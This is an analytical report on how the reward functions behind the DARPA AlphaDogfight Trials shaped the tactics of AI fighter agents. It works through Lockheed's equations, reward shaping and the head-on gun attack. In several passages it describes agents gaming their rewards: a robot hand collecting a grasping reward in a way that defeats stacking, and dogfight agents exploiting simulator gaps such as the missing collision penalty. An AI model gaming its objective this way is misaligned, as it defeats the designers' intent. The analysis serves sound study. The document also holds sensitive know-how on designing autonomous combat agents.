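The missing g-forces are a weaker objection to the score. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial* reports that the agent stayed within the F-16's g limits, so it did not win by making turns that would break the aircraft. An uncrewed aircraft has no pilot to black out, and its designers might reasonably want it to use that advantage. The omission matters more for a wingman that has to stay with a crewed leader, or for an agent flying an aircraft with safety pilots aboard.

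### What survival was worth

An agent that finished a fight with 1 per cent of its health got the same win as one that finished undamaged, although a real aircraft that badly damaged might not get home.

The simulator's reward also failed to distinguish between dying and drawing without damaging the opponent, since both scored zero. Suppose a head-on attack wins 70 per cent of fights and loses the aircraft in the rest, while a slower approach wins 60 per cent and draws the rest without damage on either side. Leaving aside the bonus for quick kills, the average reward is 0.7 for the head-on attack and 0.6 for the slower approach. An agent trained on this reward should therefore prefer the head-on attack, although a pilot who wants to survive would prefer the slower approach.

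Counting kills on both sides, as in the knockout rounds, reverses the ranking of the two tactics. The head-on attack then averages 0.7 kills and 0.3 losses per fight, a margin of 0.4, while the slower approach has a margin of 0.6. Neither measure includes damage that the winner survives.

Heron's agent made 213 kills and lost 16 aircraft against other agents, the Center for Public Integrity reported. That is an excellent tournament record, but it means losing one aircraft for about every 13 kills. Whether a commander would accept this rate depends on the mission and the cost of the aircraft. The defence writer Peter Singer suggested in the same article that AI-flown aircraft could be "sacrificial lambs", drawing enemy fire away from human pilots. A commander might well accept heavy losses for that purpose. But the score did not account for protecting a human pilot, so an agent could not learn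 when the sacrifice was worth making.

### Does the score have to cover everything?

Engineers can use a learned policy for the fight and leave the rest to other software. *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* (2026) describes such a system for simulated two-against-two fights beyond visual range. Separate routines handle collision avoidance, reactions to threats, formation flying and the return to base, and a training fight ends if a higher-priority routine takes over. A designer who divides the work this way might consider most of the trials' omissions sensible.

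This is a fair defence for formation flying and the trip home, which happen mostly before or after the fight, but it is less convincing for collisions. The agent in the trials did most of its damage in the last second before a possible collision, so a routine that kept aircraft 500 feet apart would interrupt the manoeuvre the agent had learned from the score. The agent would lose its best tactic, and would need to have trained with the routine running to find another. Friendly aircraft raise a similar difficulty, because a wingman has to keep track of them while choosing where to turn and shoot.

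### Why the organisers kept it simple

DeMay and colleagues list three questions for the trials: whether an AI algorithm could learn to fight within visual range; whether DARPA could attract a varied set of companies, including some outside the usual defence contractors; and whether a competition could speed up development. The organisers were not trying to find out whether an agent would make a good wingman, which is a much broader question. A simple score helped with all three aims because newcomers could understand it quickly and everyone could see who was winning.

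Time was also short, so APL built the simulator largely from open-source software. The aircraft model was unclassified. Replacing the gun with a cone also meant that agents didn't have to learn when to pull a trigger. Bell told Aviation Week that the data for learning this are "really sparse".

DARPA also meant the dogfight to be only a first step. According to Trevithick (2020), in *AI Claims “Flawless Victory” Going Undefeated In Digital Dogfight*, Javorsek saw it as a way into harder missions such as suppressing enemy air defences. The early score could therefore be narrow, because later stages would add what it left out. But an agent may learn habits under the early score that the later stages then have to undo.

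The organisers were mostly open about these limits. DeMay and colleagues wrote that the top agents had beaten expert pilots "with some unrealistic characteristics, such as perfect state information". Javorsek told Pressman that the result came with "plenty of caveats and disclaimers" and that pilots never trust simulation alone. Breaking Defense's *AI Slays Top F-16 Pilot In DARPA Dogfight Simulation* (2020) quoted Justin Mock, who commentated on the final for DARPA, as saying the AI worked "in this limited area, in this specific scenario".

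In a speech opening the final event, DARPA's acting deputy director, David Honey, said that the tools from the work were "now ready for weapons systems designers". That may have been true of the training methods, but the score was not evidence that the agents themselves were ready for use. Javorsek said after the final that even a perfect system would take about ten years to put into a fighter such as the F-15 or F-16.

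## Turning the score into a reward the agent can learn from

Lockheed Martin's team wrote four rewards to replace the simulator's own, which an untrained agent would almost never have earned. Three of them each trained one flying policy, and the fourth trained the selector, the supervising policy that switched among them. Pope and colleagues published the equations, and no other team's reward from the trials is as well documented. The equations show which of a commander's wishes the designers built into the rewards and where the rewards differed from the score.

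### The terms of Lockheed's reward

Each reward is a sum of terms, which the agent receives at every step. Most of the terms use a smooth switch:

S(x, k, m) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(x − m)))

The switch rises from 0 to 1 as x passes the midpoint m, and a larger k makes the rise sharper. In the table, T and A are the track angle and the adverse angle, each divided by 180 so that it runs from 0 to 1. The distance between the aircraft is d and the agent's height is h, both in feet. The closing speed, v, is in feet per second, and β sets the size of the rewards for gun hits.

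| Term | Formula |
|---|---|
| Relative position | (T − 2) × S(A, 18, ½) − T + 1 |
| Track angle | −T^λ |
| Adverse angle | −A |
| Closure | (v / 500) × [1 − S(A, 18, ½)] × S(d, 1/500, 2,900) |
| Hits given | β × G(d) × [1 − S(T, 100,000, 1/180)] |
| Hits taken | −β × R(d) × S(A, 800, 178/180) |
| Deck | −4 × [1 − S(h, 1/20, 1,300)] |
| Too close | −2 × [1 − S(A, 18, ½)] × [1 − S(d, 1/50, 800)] |

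The two gun terms depend on distance through G and R. G(d) is S(d, 1/50, 1,000) below 1,950 feet and 1 − S(d, 1/50, 2,900) at 1,950 feet and above. R(d) is S(d, 1/35, 400) below 2,250 feet and 1 − S(d, 1/200, 4,100) at 2,250 feet and above.

The table corrects two of the printed equations, which contradict the paper's prose. The prose describes one term as a penalty for taking hits and the other as a penalty for getting too close. As printed, the term for hits taken has a minus sign in front of a factor that is already negative, so the agent would gain reward when its opponent shot it. The printed too-close term penalises an agent for being more than 800 feet behind its opponent, which would drive it out of the control zone. The closure term has a smaller mismatch, because its formula omits the additional penalty that the prose describes for when the opponent closes in from behind.

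**Relative position** rewards the agent for being in the control zone. An agent directly behind its opponent and pointing at it earns 1 per step, and an agent directly in front of its opponent loses 1 wherever it points. Most of the change happens between adverse angles of 60 and 120 degrees, as the agent passes the opponent's wings.

The **track angle** term depends only on where the agent's nose points. The exponent λ sets which part of the turn matters most. The two shooting policies use 4/9, so improving the aim from 10 degrees to zero gains 0.28 per step, about as much as improving it from 180 degrees to 90. This encourages fine aim but penalises lag pursuit, in which a pilot deliberately points behind the opponent. An agent pointing 30 degrees away from its opponent loses 0.45 per step under this term, but only 0.17 under the relative position term if it is directly behind the opponent.

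**Adverse angle** penalises the agent for being anywhere except directly behind. Only early versions of the selector used it.

**Closure** rewards the agent for approaching from behind, but mostly at long range. Closing at 250 feet per second earns about 0.5 per step at 5,000 feet and 0.01 at 1,000 feet, so the agent has little reason to rush in and overshoot.

The reward terms **hits given** and **hits taken** approximate the simulator's damage. The reward for hits given applies when the agent's nose points within 1 degree of the opponent. The penalty for hits taken applies when the opponent's nose points within about 2 degrees of the agent, at ranges from about 400 to 4,100 feet. The agent therefore loses reward in some positions where the opponent could not have damaged it.

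**Deck** penalises low flying. The penalty is 2 per step at 1,300 feet and almost exactly 4 at the hard deck.

**Too close** discourages the agent from overshooting an opponent it is chasing. It applies only when the agent is behind the opponent, so it does not penalise an agent that is about to collide head-on.

The control-zone policy, the conservative shooter and the selector that Lockheed entered in the final each use a β of the same size for hits given and hits taken. The agent's own aircraft is therefore valued about as highly as the opponent's, except that the penalty covers a wider area. In the aggressive shooter, β varies with distance and differs between the two terms. At 800 feet, for example, it is 2 for hits given and about 3.8 for hits taken. A commander with cheap uncrewed aircraft might want a smaller penalty for hits taken, and one with few aircraft might want a larger one.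 Designers could easily change the penalty, but they would then have to retrain the agent.

### The three flying policies

The policies combined these terms in different ways. Each learned to fight a whole dogfight by itself, and training took up to a month.

| Policy | Terms | β | Starting positions in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control zone | Relative position, closure, hits given and taken, deck, too close | 3 | Half random, half with one aircraft already in the other's weapons engagement zone |
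| Aggressive shooter | Track angle, hits given and taken, deck | 2 to 4, depending on distance | All with one aircraft already in the other's zone |
| Conservative shooter | Track angle, hits given and taken, deck | 3 | All with one aircraft already in the other's zone |

The aggressive shooter's reward for a hit, β × G(d), peaks at 3.7 at about 1,200 feet and is 2.4 at 2,500 feet. The conservative shooter earns 3 at both distances, so it has less reason to give up a steady long-range shot for a more damaging one. Neither reward falls with distance as steeply as damage did in the simulator, where a shot from 1,200 feet did 3.6 times as much damage per second as one from 2,500 feet.

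Pilots' advice helped the team design the control-zone reward. Experts, including a former pilot and an Air Force officer, also watched playbacks of the trained policies, and the team adjusted the rewards until it was satisfied with the behaviour. This let pilots object to behaviour that nobody had thought to put in a formula. But Pope and colleagues say the experts watched only "a few playbacks", so they could easily have missed rare behaviour.

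The resulting rewards were uneven. For example, the control-zone policy had a penalty for getting too close from behind, but the two shooter policies had no collision penalty.

The published rewards also contain no bonus for winning. The agent earns reward at every step until its opponent is destroyed, so a slower kill can earn more. The following example is this report's own calculation from the equations. Suppose the control-zone policy sits directly behind an opponent that cannot escape, matching its speed and staying aimed at it. The policy earns 1 per step for position and 3 for hits. At 1,500 feet it destroys the opponent in 1.7 seconds and earns a discounted total of about 230. At 2,500 feet the kill takes 5 seconds and earns about 370.

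The slower kill is therefore worth about 60 per cent more, whereas the simulator's own reward favoured quick kills. A real opponent would try to escape, so the agent still has some reason to hurry. Pope and colleagues believe they inadvertently trained the agent to give away near victories, because it neither observed the opponent's health nor earned a reward proportional to it.

The team also multiplied both aircraft's health by ten when training the shooters. Some fights had been ending one step after the first hit, and longer fights gave the agent more practice at shooting and evading. But the extra health also made the first hits less decisive than in the tournament.

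### What the agent earned for a head-on position

The policies differ most when the agent is directly in front of its opponent and pointing at it. The track angle is then zero and the adverse angle is 180 degrees, so T = 0 and A = 1. The figures here come from this report's own reading of the equations; Lockheed did not report them.

For the control-zone policy, the switch S(1, 18, ½) is 0.9999, so the relative position term gives

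(0 − 2) × 0.9999 − 0 + 1 ≈ −1

For the shooters, the track-angle term gives

−0^(4/9) = 0

An agent can earn at most zero from the track-angle term. The control-zone policy would gain 2 per step by moving from in front of the opponent to directly behind it while still pointing at it, but a shooter would gain nothing from this term. Pope and colleagues report that, as a result, the shooters learned to attack from all sides, including head-on.

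Even the control-zone policy could gain reward from a head-on shot. If it had its opponent in the gun's cone and the opponent was aiming elsewhere, it would receive 3 for the hit and lose 1 for the position, a net gain of 2. The same shot from behind would gain 4. If both aircraft were aiming accurately, the two gun terms would cancel and the policy would lose 1. The reward therefore discouraged head-on attacks without ruling them out, much as tactical doctrine does.

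### The selector and the exchange of fire

The team froze the three flying policies before training the selector, so the selector could learn when to use each policy but not change how it flew. In tests, the aggressive shooter did better from head-to-head starts and the control-zone policy did better from neutral ones, so the selector could benefit from learning which to use in each situation.

In the version Lockheed entered in the final, the selector's reward was the sum of the track angle, hits given, hits taken and deck terms, with β at 5 and λ at 1. The team made the gun terms dominant so that the selector's strategies would fit the simulator's scoring, and included the small track-angle penalty to provide feedback between shots.

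This choice limited the influence of the pilots' advice. In the first six versions of the selector, an adverse-angle penalty gave it a direct incentive to get behind the opponent, but from version 7 onwards it had no such incentive. It could still choose a policy that favoured the control zone, but it learned to do so only if that improved its aim and its balance of hits.

The gun terms did not follow the simulator's damage closely either. The next table, also calculated for this report from the equations, shows the selector's reward per step if two aircraft pointed straight at each other.

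| Distance (feet) | Simulator's damage per second to each aircraft | Reward for hits given | Penalty for hits taken | Net reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,500 | 0 | 0.0 | −4.8 | −4.8 |
| 2,500 | 0.2 | 5.0 | −5.0 | 0.0 |
| 1,500 | 0.6 | 5.0 | −5.0 | 0.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.8 | 2.5 | −5.0 | −2.5 |
| 800 | 0.88 | 0.1 | −5.0 | −4.9 |
| 500 | 1.0 | 0.0 | −4.7 | −4.7 |

At 1,500 feet the two terms cancel. The reward for hits given then fades out around 1,000 feet and is about 2 per cent of its full value at 800 feet. The penalty for hits taken stays near its full value down to about 500 feet and falls to half at 400. An agent that kept closing towards 500 feet, where the simulator counted the most damage, would lose nearly 5 per step.

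The selector therefore had a strong incentive to leave an exchange of fire before reaching the most damaging distance. This fits the final it lost to Heron, in which the agent appeared to break off inside 800 feet, although Pope and colleagues suspect the cause was training with ten times the normal health.

In a fast head-on pass, an agent has to turn away long before the aircraft are 1,000 feet apart to stay outside the 500-foot bubble, so fading out the reward at that distance is not enough to keep them apart.

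### Thirteen versions of the agent

Pope and colleagues tested thirteen versions of the full agent in 300 fights each, 100 against each of three opponents: version 1, the conservative shooter alone and the aggressive shooter alone. The last column gives total wins minus losses against all three. Every version from 7 onwards used all three flying policies.

| Version | Terms in the selector's reward | Other changes | Wins minus losses |
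|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adverse angle, hits, deck | Early control-zone policy and conservative shooter | 52 |
| 6 | Adverse angle, hits, deck | Newer control-zone policy and aggressive shooter | 95 |
| 7 | Track angle, hits, deck | Conservative shooter added | 111 |
| 8 | Track angle, hits, deck | Selector's inputs and outputs cut to fewer decimal places | 98 |
| 9a | Track angle, hits, deck | Same cut for the flying policies; 5 days' training | 116 |
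| 9b | Track angle, hits, deck | As 9a, with 6 days' training | 134 |
| 10 | Hits only | Control-zone policy trained for a week longer | 91 |
| 11a | Track angle, hits, deck | As 10, with new starting positions; 3 days' training | 119 |
| 11b | Track angle, hits, deck | As 11a, with 4 days' training | 126 |

Versions 2 to 5 scored between 56 and 77. Lockheed entered version 9b in the final because it had the highest total.

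These figures do not isolate the effect of the reward. The total rose by 16 between versions 6 and 7, when the team replaced the adverse-angle term with the track-angle term but also added a third flying policy. Between 9a and 9b, one extra day of training raised the total by 18. If the fights were independent, chance would typically move each total by about 14. Because Lockheed picked the highest of thirteen totals, 134 probably overstates how good version 9b was.

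Version 10, which dropped the track-angle and deck terms, offers the best evidence that they helped. Its total was 43 lower than 9b's and at least 28 lower than those of versions 11a and 11b, which used the same flying policies. It seems to have scored lower because it won fewer fights rather than because it lost more. It won 150 and lost 59, while version 9b won 191 and lost 57. With no reward for pointing at a distant opponent, version 10 let more fights run out of time. It went below the hard deck in only three fights, perhaps because its flying policies had already learned to stay above it.

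The team cut decimal places because the same agent's outputs differed by about one part in a million on different graphics processors. They found that over thousands of steps, these differences could turn a win into a loss. Because the fights were so sensitive, a clean comparison of rewards would need several training runs for each reward, with everything else held constant, and many more fights.

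Two of the three test opponents were also Lockheed's own shooters. A version that did well against them had not necessarily improved against Heron, and had not shown that it could fly with a leader.

### When extra rewards leave the best policy unchanged

An agent can learn to collect an intermediate reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. *Calculated Moves* (Toubman, 2020), a Leiden University dissertation on generating air combat behaviour, gives an example from robotics. Researchers training a robot hand to stack blocks gave it an intermediate reward for grasping one, and in one case the hand learned a grip that made stacking impossible.

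In 1999 the computer scientists Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed how to add rewards without changing which policy is best. Their method, potential-based shaping, gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, that measures how promising the state is. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it earns an extra reward of

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Over a whole fight the extra rewards add up to

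F₀ + γF₁ + γ²F₂ + … = −Φ(s₀)

provided that the potential is zero once the fight has ended. All the potentials in between cancel, because each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus. The total depends only on the starting state, s₀, so every policy that starts there receives the same extra amount and the ranking of policies stays the same. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that no other form of extra reward guarantees this in every environment.

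Pope and colleagues cite this work, but their terms do not have this form. A potential-based version of the track-angle term would reward the agent for turning towards its opponent and take the reward back if it turned away. Lockheed's shooters instead earned more for every step they kept pointing at the opponent. A shooter's reward was 0.73 higher per step, or about 37 per second, when it pointed straight at its opponent than when it pointed 90 degrees away. The relative position term works the same way.

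The closure term comes closer because it depends on a change in distance, but it applies only while the agent is behind its opponent. With the term as printed, an agent could earn reward by approaching from behind, overshoot, fly away in front with no penalty from this term, and come round to earn the reward again. Lockheed's gun terms replaced the simulator's damage with a quantity that varied differently with distance, which could also change the best policy.

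Potential-based shaping would not necessarily have been a better choice for Lockheed, because it preserves the best policy for the original score, including any faults in that score. The simulator counted a shot from the front as equal to one from behind, so an agent trained with potential-based shaping would still have had no lasting reason to prefer the control zone. A designer who thinks the score omits something a commander wants has to add terms that change the best policy, and those terms may also change it in unintended ways.

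The guarantee is also about the best possible policy, which training may never find, so two rewards with the same best policy can produce quite different agents after a month of training.

### A curriculum as the alternative

The Applied Physics Laboratory was wary of shaping, so it changed the order of the agent's tasks instead. DeMay and colleagues describe a training system that tested the agent at intervals and moved it one stage closer to the full fight if it had won often enough.

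Aurora Flight Sciences, another of the finalists, published an example of such a curriculum. In Hussain, Gaudio and colleagues (2021), in *The intersection between Machine Learning & Guidance, Navigation, and Controls (GNC)*, a set of workshop slides, the stages are:

1. The agent starts directly behind its opponent.
2. It starts from other attacking positions.
3. It starts on equal terms.
4. It starts on the defensive.
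5. It starts directly in front of its opponent.

Starting the agent behind its opponent makes a sparse reward much easier to find, because small movements of the nose may be enough to score. The agent can then learn to reach that position from further away.

The two teams disagree about how much work a curriculum saves. DeMay and colleagues argue that a good curriculum can remove the need for shaping. Hussain and colleagues list "more reward tuning/design" among its requirements, along with more work on the training environment. Aurora used handcrafted rewards with its curriculum and had drawn on objective functions designed by pilots for an earlier, rule-based agent. This suggests that a curriculum does not always replace shaping, but the slides report no experiment comparing the two.

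Lockheed's agent first fought easy scripted opponents, then faced stronger ones after it had won more fights than it lost. It trained against thirty opponents, in addition to copies of itself.

A curriculum changes what the agent practises but not the final reward. If that reward ignores near-collisions, which matter to a commander, an agent that completes every stage still has no incentive to avoid them. Shaping is riskier, but it can add a preference that the score lacks.

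### Experiments that compared rewards

Toubman ran a more controlled comparison than Lockheed's, in a different kind of fight. Two simulated fighters learned to defeat one scripted opponent with missiles. The learning method, dynamic scripting, adjusts how likely an agent is to use each of a set of written rules. Toubman tested three rewards in four scenarios, with 150 training runs for each combination:

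- **Binary reward.** The agents received 1 for a win and 0 otherwise.
- **Domain reward.** A win earned three-quarters, plus up to one-eighth for using few missiles and one-eighth for winning quickly. A loss could still earn up to a quarter if the agents fired many missiles and survived for a long time.
- **Air-to-air reward.** The agents earned reward according to each missile's probability of destroying its target, whether or not a real missile would have hit. The fight then continued, and later missiles earned a share of what was left. If the first missile had a 10 per cent chance and the second an 80 per cent chance, they earned 0.1 and 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

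| Reward | Average final win rate | Average turning point (fights; lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | 63.5% | 27.8 |
| Domain | 62.5% | 30.4 |
| Air-to-air | 71.5% | 26.9 |

The domain reward contained more expert knowledge, but it did not improve on a simple reward for winning. Toubman attributes its poor results to the extra terms for missiles and time, but notes that other weights might have worked better. The air-to-air reward produced a significantly higher final win rate than either of the others.

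The air-to-air reward gave the agents credit for a good shot even if the missile would have missed, so luck counted for less, as it does when an instructor assesses a pilot. It is less clear how much of the improvement came from the reward itself, because the fights continued after a missile reached its target and the agents could also learn from more shots in each fight.

The result does not transfer directly to the AlphaDogfight Trials, where the simulated gun involved no luck and an agent would have gained little from a reward that removes luck. The disappointing domain reward is more relevant, because it shows that reward terms can fail to help even when an expert finds them reasonable.

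Other designers have put very different values on winning and surviving. Toubman describes a 2015 measure by Yao and colleagues that gave 70 per cent of its weight to the outcome, 20 per cent to time spent safe from radar and missiles, and 10 per cent to the share of missiles that hit. In a 2018 gun-fighting simulation by Leuenberger and Wiering, each bullet that hit added 5 to the agent's reward, five hits destroyed an aircraft, and losing its own aircraft subtracted 25. A kill and a loss therefore had equal and opposite values, much as in the gun terms of Lockheed's selector.

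Emanuele Greco's master's thesis, *ACE - Autonomous Combat Environment* (2026), offers a more recent comparison. Despite its name, it is a university project in Milan and not part of DARPA's programme. Greco trained pairs of agents in a realistic flight simulator with two types of reward. The first was zero-sum, meaning one agent's gain was the other's loss. The second gave each agent its own shaped reward, with terms for distance, aim, hits and safe altitude.

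In ten test fights after the shorter training runs, neither zero-sum agent landed a shot, whether the agents could observe their opponents or received only their own flight data. With the shaped reward and only their own flight data, the two agents landed averages of 2.5 and 4.0 shots, although the results varied widely from fight to fight.

Greco's conclusion that the shaped reward gave clearer feedback for learning to attack is plausible, but the two rewards differed in their firing zones as well as in whether they were zero-sum. The shaped reward's zone reached 1,500 metres and 30 degrees from the nose, compared with 900 metres and 15 degrees for the zero-sum reward, so agents could find it more easily. Greco also used one fixed random seed, so the experiment doesn't show how much the results would change if training were repeated.

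The shaped reward, designed more than five years after the trials to encourage agents to engage, still favours aim far more than position, as Lockheed's shooters did. Its basic combat term gives 0.35 for pointing at the opponent and only 0.05 for being behind it. An agent that points at its opponent head-on therefore earns only 0.05 less than one that does so from behind, before any penalty for the opponent's fire.

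### What Heron has disclosed

Much less is public about the reward behind Heron's winning agent. In an interview with Host for *Heron Systems turns focus to small UAVs after DARPA AlphaDogfight Trials win*, Brett Darcey, Heron's vice president of research, credited the win to using reinforcement learning for everything from controlling the aircraft to choosing tactics. He contrasted this with teams that used expert rules or a hierarchy of policies. Heron also reviewed its agent's flights with a subcontractor to find weaknesses.

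Aviation Week reported that the agents in Heron's training league had different rewards. Neither account gives the terms or weights of those rewards, or says whether Heron rewarded agents for getting behind the opponent, penalised near-collisions, or relied mainly on the simulator's score.

Lockheed's equations can't be used to infer Heron's reward. They show that rewarding aim, with no preference for position, can produce head-on attacks, but Heron's agent might have learned the same attack from a reward based only on damage in the simulator. Any explanation of its tactics has to rely on the score, its training opponents and the way it fought.

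## The head-on gun attack: what produced it and whether a commander would want it

Heron's agent, Falco, opened most of its fights by turning straight towards its opponent, keeping its nose pointed at the other aircraft as they closed, and veering away at the last moment. Heron won the final against Lockheed 16–4. According to Pope and colleagues, Lockheed's agent did not survive the first nose-to-nose exchange in most of the fights. When it did survive, it could generally reach a better position than Falco and keep it.

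Falco needed a little longer against the human pilot, Banger. In The War Zone's *Navy F/A-18 Squadron Commander’s Take On AI Repeatedly Beating Real Pilot*, Colin Price, who commanded a US Navy F/A-18 squadron, counted 15 valid gun attacks by Falco in the five fights, an average of three per kill, and none by Banger. DeMay and colleagues describe "quick kills at the merge" (the moment when two approaching aircraft meet) and say that Banger did not survive these early merges until the last fight.

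In that fight Banger refused the head-on pass. He turned out of Falco's plane of turn and used hard turns to open up some distance. The fight descended to the hard deck, where the two aircraft flew separate circles at 9 g. The advantage in such a fight goes to the aircraft that can swing its nose round faster, and Falco won that contest too. Banger was sitting in a chair, but a pilot in a real aircraft would have found the turns exhausting. Price once went home and took a nap after holding 9 g in a centrifuge for about 30 seconds.

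Peterson (2020) reported in *Rise of the Machines?* that Falco learned Banger's patterns after each fight and became more aggressive. But the organisers had barred the agents from learning during the event, so Falco must already have been able to fight a long turning battle. It favoured the head-on attack but had other ways to win.

Javorsek told Aviation Week that both aircraft routinely broke the limits on separation and gun angle. If Falco flew within 500 feet of Banger, both aircraft broke the separation limit, so his remark doesn't show that the human and machine pilots were equally willing to break the limits.

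### Why Falco learned to attack head-on

Heron has not published its reward equations, but its vice president, Brett Darcey, outlined them in Overt Defense's *Exclusive Interview* (2020). He described a "relatively simple" reward based mainly on the track angle and the distance to the target, with "some other things built off of that". Neither main quantity depends on the adverse angle, so an agent pointing at its opponent from 1,000 feet in front would score the same on both as one pointing at it from 1,000 feet behind. The main terms therefore allowed head-on attacks without favouring them.

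"We never told it to shoot on the merge like that", said Darcey, who thinks the preference came from the training league. As Heron's agents got better at conventional manoeuvres, none could hold another in the gun's cone, and many fights ended in draws. Some agents then found they could open with a head-on shot, and try to set up another if the opponent avoided it. These agents won more often, and Heron selected the winners.

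This is Darcey's guess, and Heron's interviews describe no experiment that tested it, but it makes sense given how the organisers scored a fight. Two equally good agents that always draw win no fights, but if they fly at each other and one is shot down each time, each wins half. Judging agents only on win rate should therefore favour flying head-on, even though each agent loses its aircraft in half its fights.

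Heron's choice of which agents to keep therefore mattered as well as the reward. If Heron had ranked them by, say, kills minus three times losses, it might have entered a more cautious agent from the same league without changing any agent's reward. Developers could also apply a commander's preferences at this stage with little extra work, provided the league contained some cautious agents.

The league was meant to make Falco robust. Darcey compared it to the one behind AlphaStar, DeepMind's agent for the strategy game StarCraft II. In a question-and-answer session after the final, Falco's lead developer, Benjamin Bell, said that training against 102 different agents had made Falco robust enough to beat any opponent, Tech Monitor reported. Such variety helps to weed out tactics that work against only one kind of opponent, but it can't weed out tactics that exploit the simulator, because all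 102 agents fought in the same one. If near misses carried no penalty there, for example, an agent could risk them against any opponent.

Lockheed's agent provides some evidence that the simulator's score was an important cause. It also took aggressive head-on shots, including in its own 5–0 win over a human pilot, even though Lockheed worked separately and used a different learning method, different rewards and a different control rate. A peculiarity of Heron's training is therefore unlikely to explain the tactic. However, parts of Lockheed's agent had also learned from rewards for aim that ignored position, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the score from the effect of rewarding aim.

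### Why Falco was so good at it

The score made the attack attractive, but an agent needed very accurate aim to benefit from it, which required perfect information about the opponent and smooth control. Darcey said Heron concentrated first on expert handling of the aircraft, because an agent that recognised an opportunity but could not fly well enough to take it would be useless.

Falco adjusted its controls about 10 times a second, while Lockheed's agent did so 50 times. Bell told Aviation Week that, at the slower rate, Falco had to plan its path three seconds ahead to keep its opponent in the cone. A fast head-on pass through the damage zone lasts about two seconds, so Falco had to plan for the whole pass at once. An agent that can adjust its controls 50 times a second has less need to plan, but each adjustment can also disturb its aim.

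The slower rate may also have helped Falco to learn. Heron has not disclosed its discount factor, but if it used 0.99 per step, as Lockheed did, a reward three seconds away would keep 74 per cent of its value at 10 steps a second, but only 22 per cent at 50.

Heron also changed its learning method after its agents stopped improving with soft actor-critic, the method Lockheed used. In February or March 2020 it switched to proximal policy optimisation, which limits how much each update can change the policy, and largely restarted training. The pandemic delayed the final, which gave Heron time to benefit from the switch. Darcey said the other leading teams caught up during the extra months, and that Heron might have lost if the final had taken place in June or July.

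Falco had a great deal of practice, though less than some reports suggest. Aviation Week wrote of billions of dogfights, but Darcey told Overt Defense that the four billion training examples were steps of time, which he thought were a tenth of a second each. He put Falco's total experience at 31 years of flying. That would be about 3.3 million fights if every one ran the full 300 seconds, and perhaps tens of millions if most ended early. (Four billion steps of a tenth of a second come to only 13 years, but Heron described four billion as a minimum.)

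Heron's work to keep its agents above the hard deck helps to explain why Banger's change of tactics failed in the fifth fight, but it does not explain why Falco attacked head-on.

### Why Lockheed's agent broke off

Lockheed's agent appeared to stop attacking inside 800 feet to set up the next exchange, while Falco kept attacking. Pope and colleagues suspect that the tenfold health used in training caused this. The agent also could not observe its opponent's health, so it could not tell when an opponent was nearly dead and worth finishing off.

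Under the simulator's damage formula, an agent that broke off a head-on attack could lose the fight by doing so. Suppose Falco and Lockheed's agent, both with perfect aim, close at 1,200 feet per second. By the time they are 800 feet apart, each has lost 81 per cent of its health. If Lockheed's agent then turns away, Falco needs another fifth of a second to destroy it, at a distance of about 550 feet. Even a 9 g turn would move Lockheed's aircraft only about 6 feet sideways in that time, leaving it inside Falco's cone, whose edge is nearly 10 feet from the centre line at that distance. Falco wins with 19 per cent of its health left. This fits the report by Pope and colleagues that the winner usually had only a little health remaining.

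If both agents had had ten times the health, the same exchange would have taken about a tenth of the health of Lockheed's agent and about 8 per cent of Falco's. Giving up the last fifth of a second for a better position would then have been sensible, but in the tournament it was fatal.

Tenfold health doesn't explain why the agent broke off at about 800 feet rather than at some other distance. The reward for hits had faded almost to nothing by that point, while the penalty for being hit had not. This may be why the agent broke off there, though Pope and colleagues do not mention it.

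Lockheed could find out how much each cause mattered by retraining the agent with normal health and the same rewards. If it still broke off at 800 feet, the fading reward would be the likelier cause. Either way, breaking off at that distance was probably a side effect of the training, since nobody seems to have chosen it as a safety rule. It would be a poor rule anyway, because an aircraft closing at 1,200 feet per second would go from 800 feet to the 500-foot bubble in a quarter of a second.

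### Is it a good tactic?

Some critics regard the head-on attack as an exploit that succeeds only because of a flaw or simplification in the simulator. Others, who agree with them on some points, think it is a good tactic that human pilots have learned to avoid.

Edward Hunt makes a strong case against the attack in *Welcome to the future of air combat*. He argues that Falco took no account of anything beyond the next five to ten seconds, which would be "horrendously dangerous" in real combat and almost certain to lose against several aircraft with a mixture of weapons. Banger mostly manoeuvred for a better position rather than take low-probability shots that would lose him energy, which is sensible when another enemy may be nearby. Falco could take every shot because the simulation ended with the fight.

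Price, writing in The War Zone, judges the attack more favourably. He considers it a low-probability shot for a human, who would have about three seconds to track the target, judge the shot and fire while trying to avoid a collision. But he was impressed that Falco managed it several times. He also emphasises that the goal at the merge is to shoot first. Practice fights can hide this because pilots continue after the first exchange of simulated shots. Pilots who are proud of their gun footage may realise only at the debriefing that the opponent had hit them well before they fired.

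Price's advice to shoot first supports attacking early, though not necessarily with a gun. Modern fighters carry missiles, and an opponent with a suitable one could shoot at Falco before Falco came within gun range. The trials did not include missiles, so they cannot show whether Falco would have reached the merge.

Price and Banger both think training discourages human pilots from taking this shot. Pilots can't practise it, so it doesn't become a habit. Banger told Aviation Week that he might be uncomfortable taking such a shot or risking a collision, "and the AI would exploit that". Scharre (2023) similarly writes in *AI’s Inhuman Advantage* that Falco "fought differently" in the final, using a shot that pilots' training bans, and that it had learned to do this without anyone programming it to.

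Training habits explain why Banger was at a disadvantage, but they don't show that the head-on shot would work with a real gun. Pilots avoid it in training because they might collide, and Falco learned it in a simulator that did not penalise near-collisions. Falco's discovery of the tactic is therefore weak evidence that pilots have been wrong to neglect it.

If Falco benefited from Banger's habits, it should do worse against opponents that lack them. Lockheed's agent had no such habits and destroyed Falco in four fights out of 20, while Banger never hit Falco. Banger had other handicaps, such as the virtual-reality headset, so habit is only part of the explanation. But for a commander facing uncrewed enemy aircraft, or pilots trained under different rules, the fights against Lockheed's agent are probably the better guide.

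Banger, who lost to the tactic, told Aviation Week that he would love to have it used on his own side, provided it was used by an autonomous aircraft in combat against a single adversary. Hunt's main objection concerns fights with many aircraft, and he accepts that the same software could be very useful in a missile or in an uncrewed aircraft that has a limited task and doesn't need to survive. The two may well agree about using it on a cheap aircraft sent against a lone enemy.

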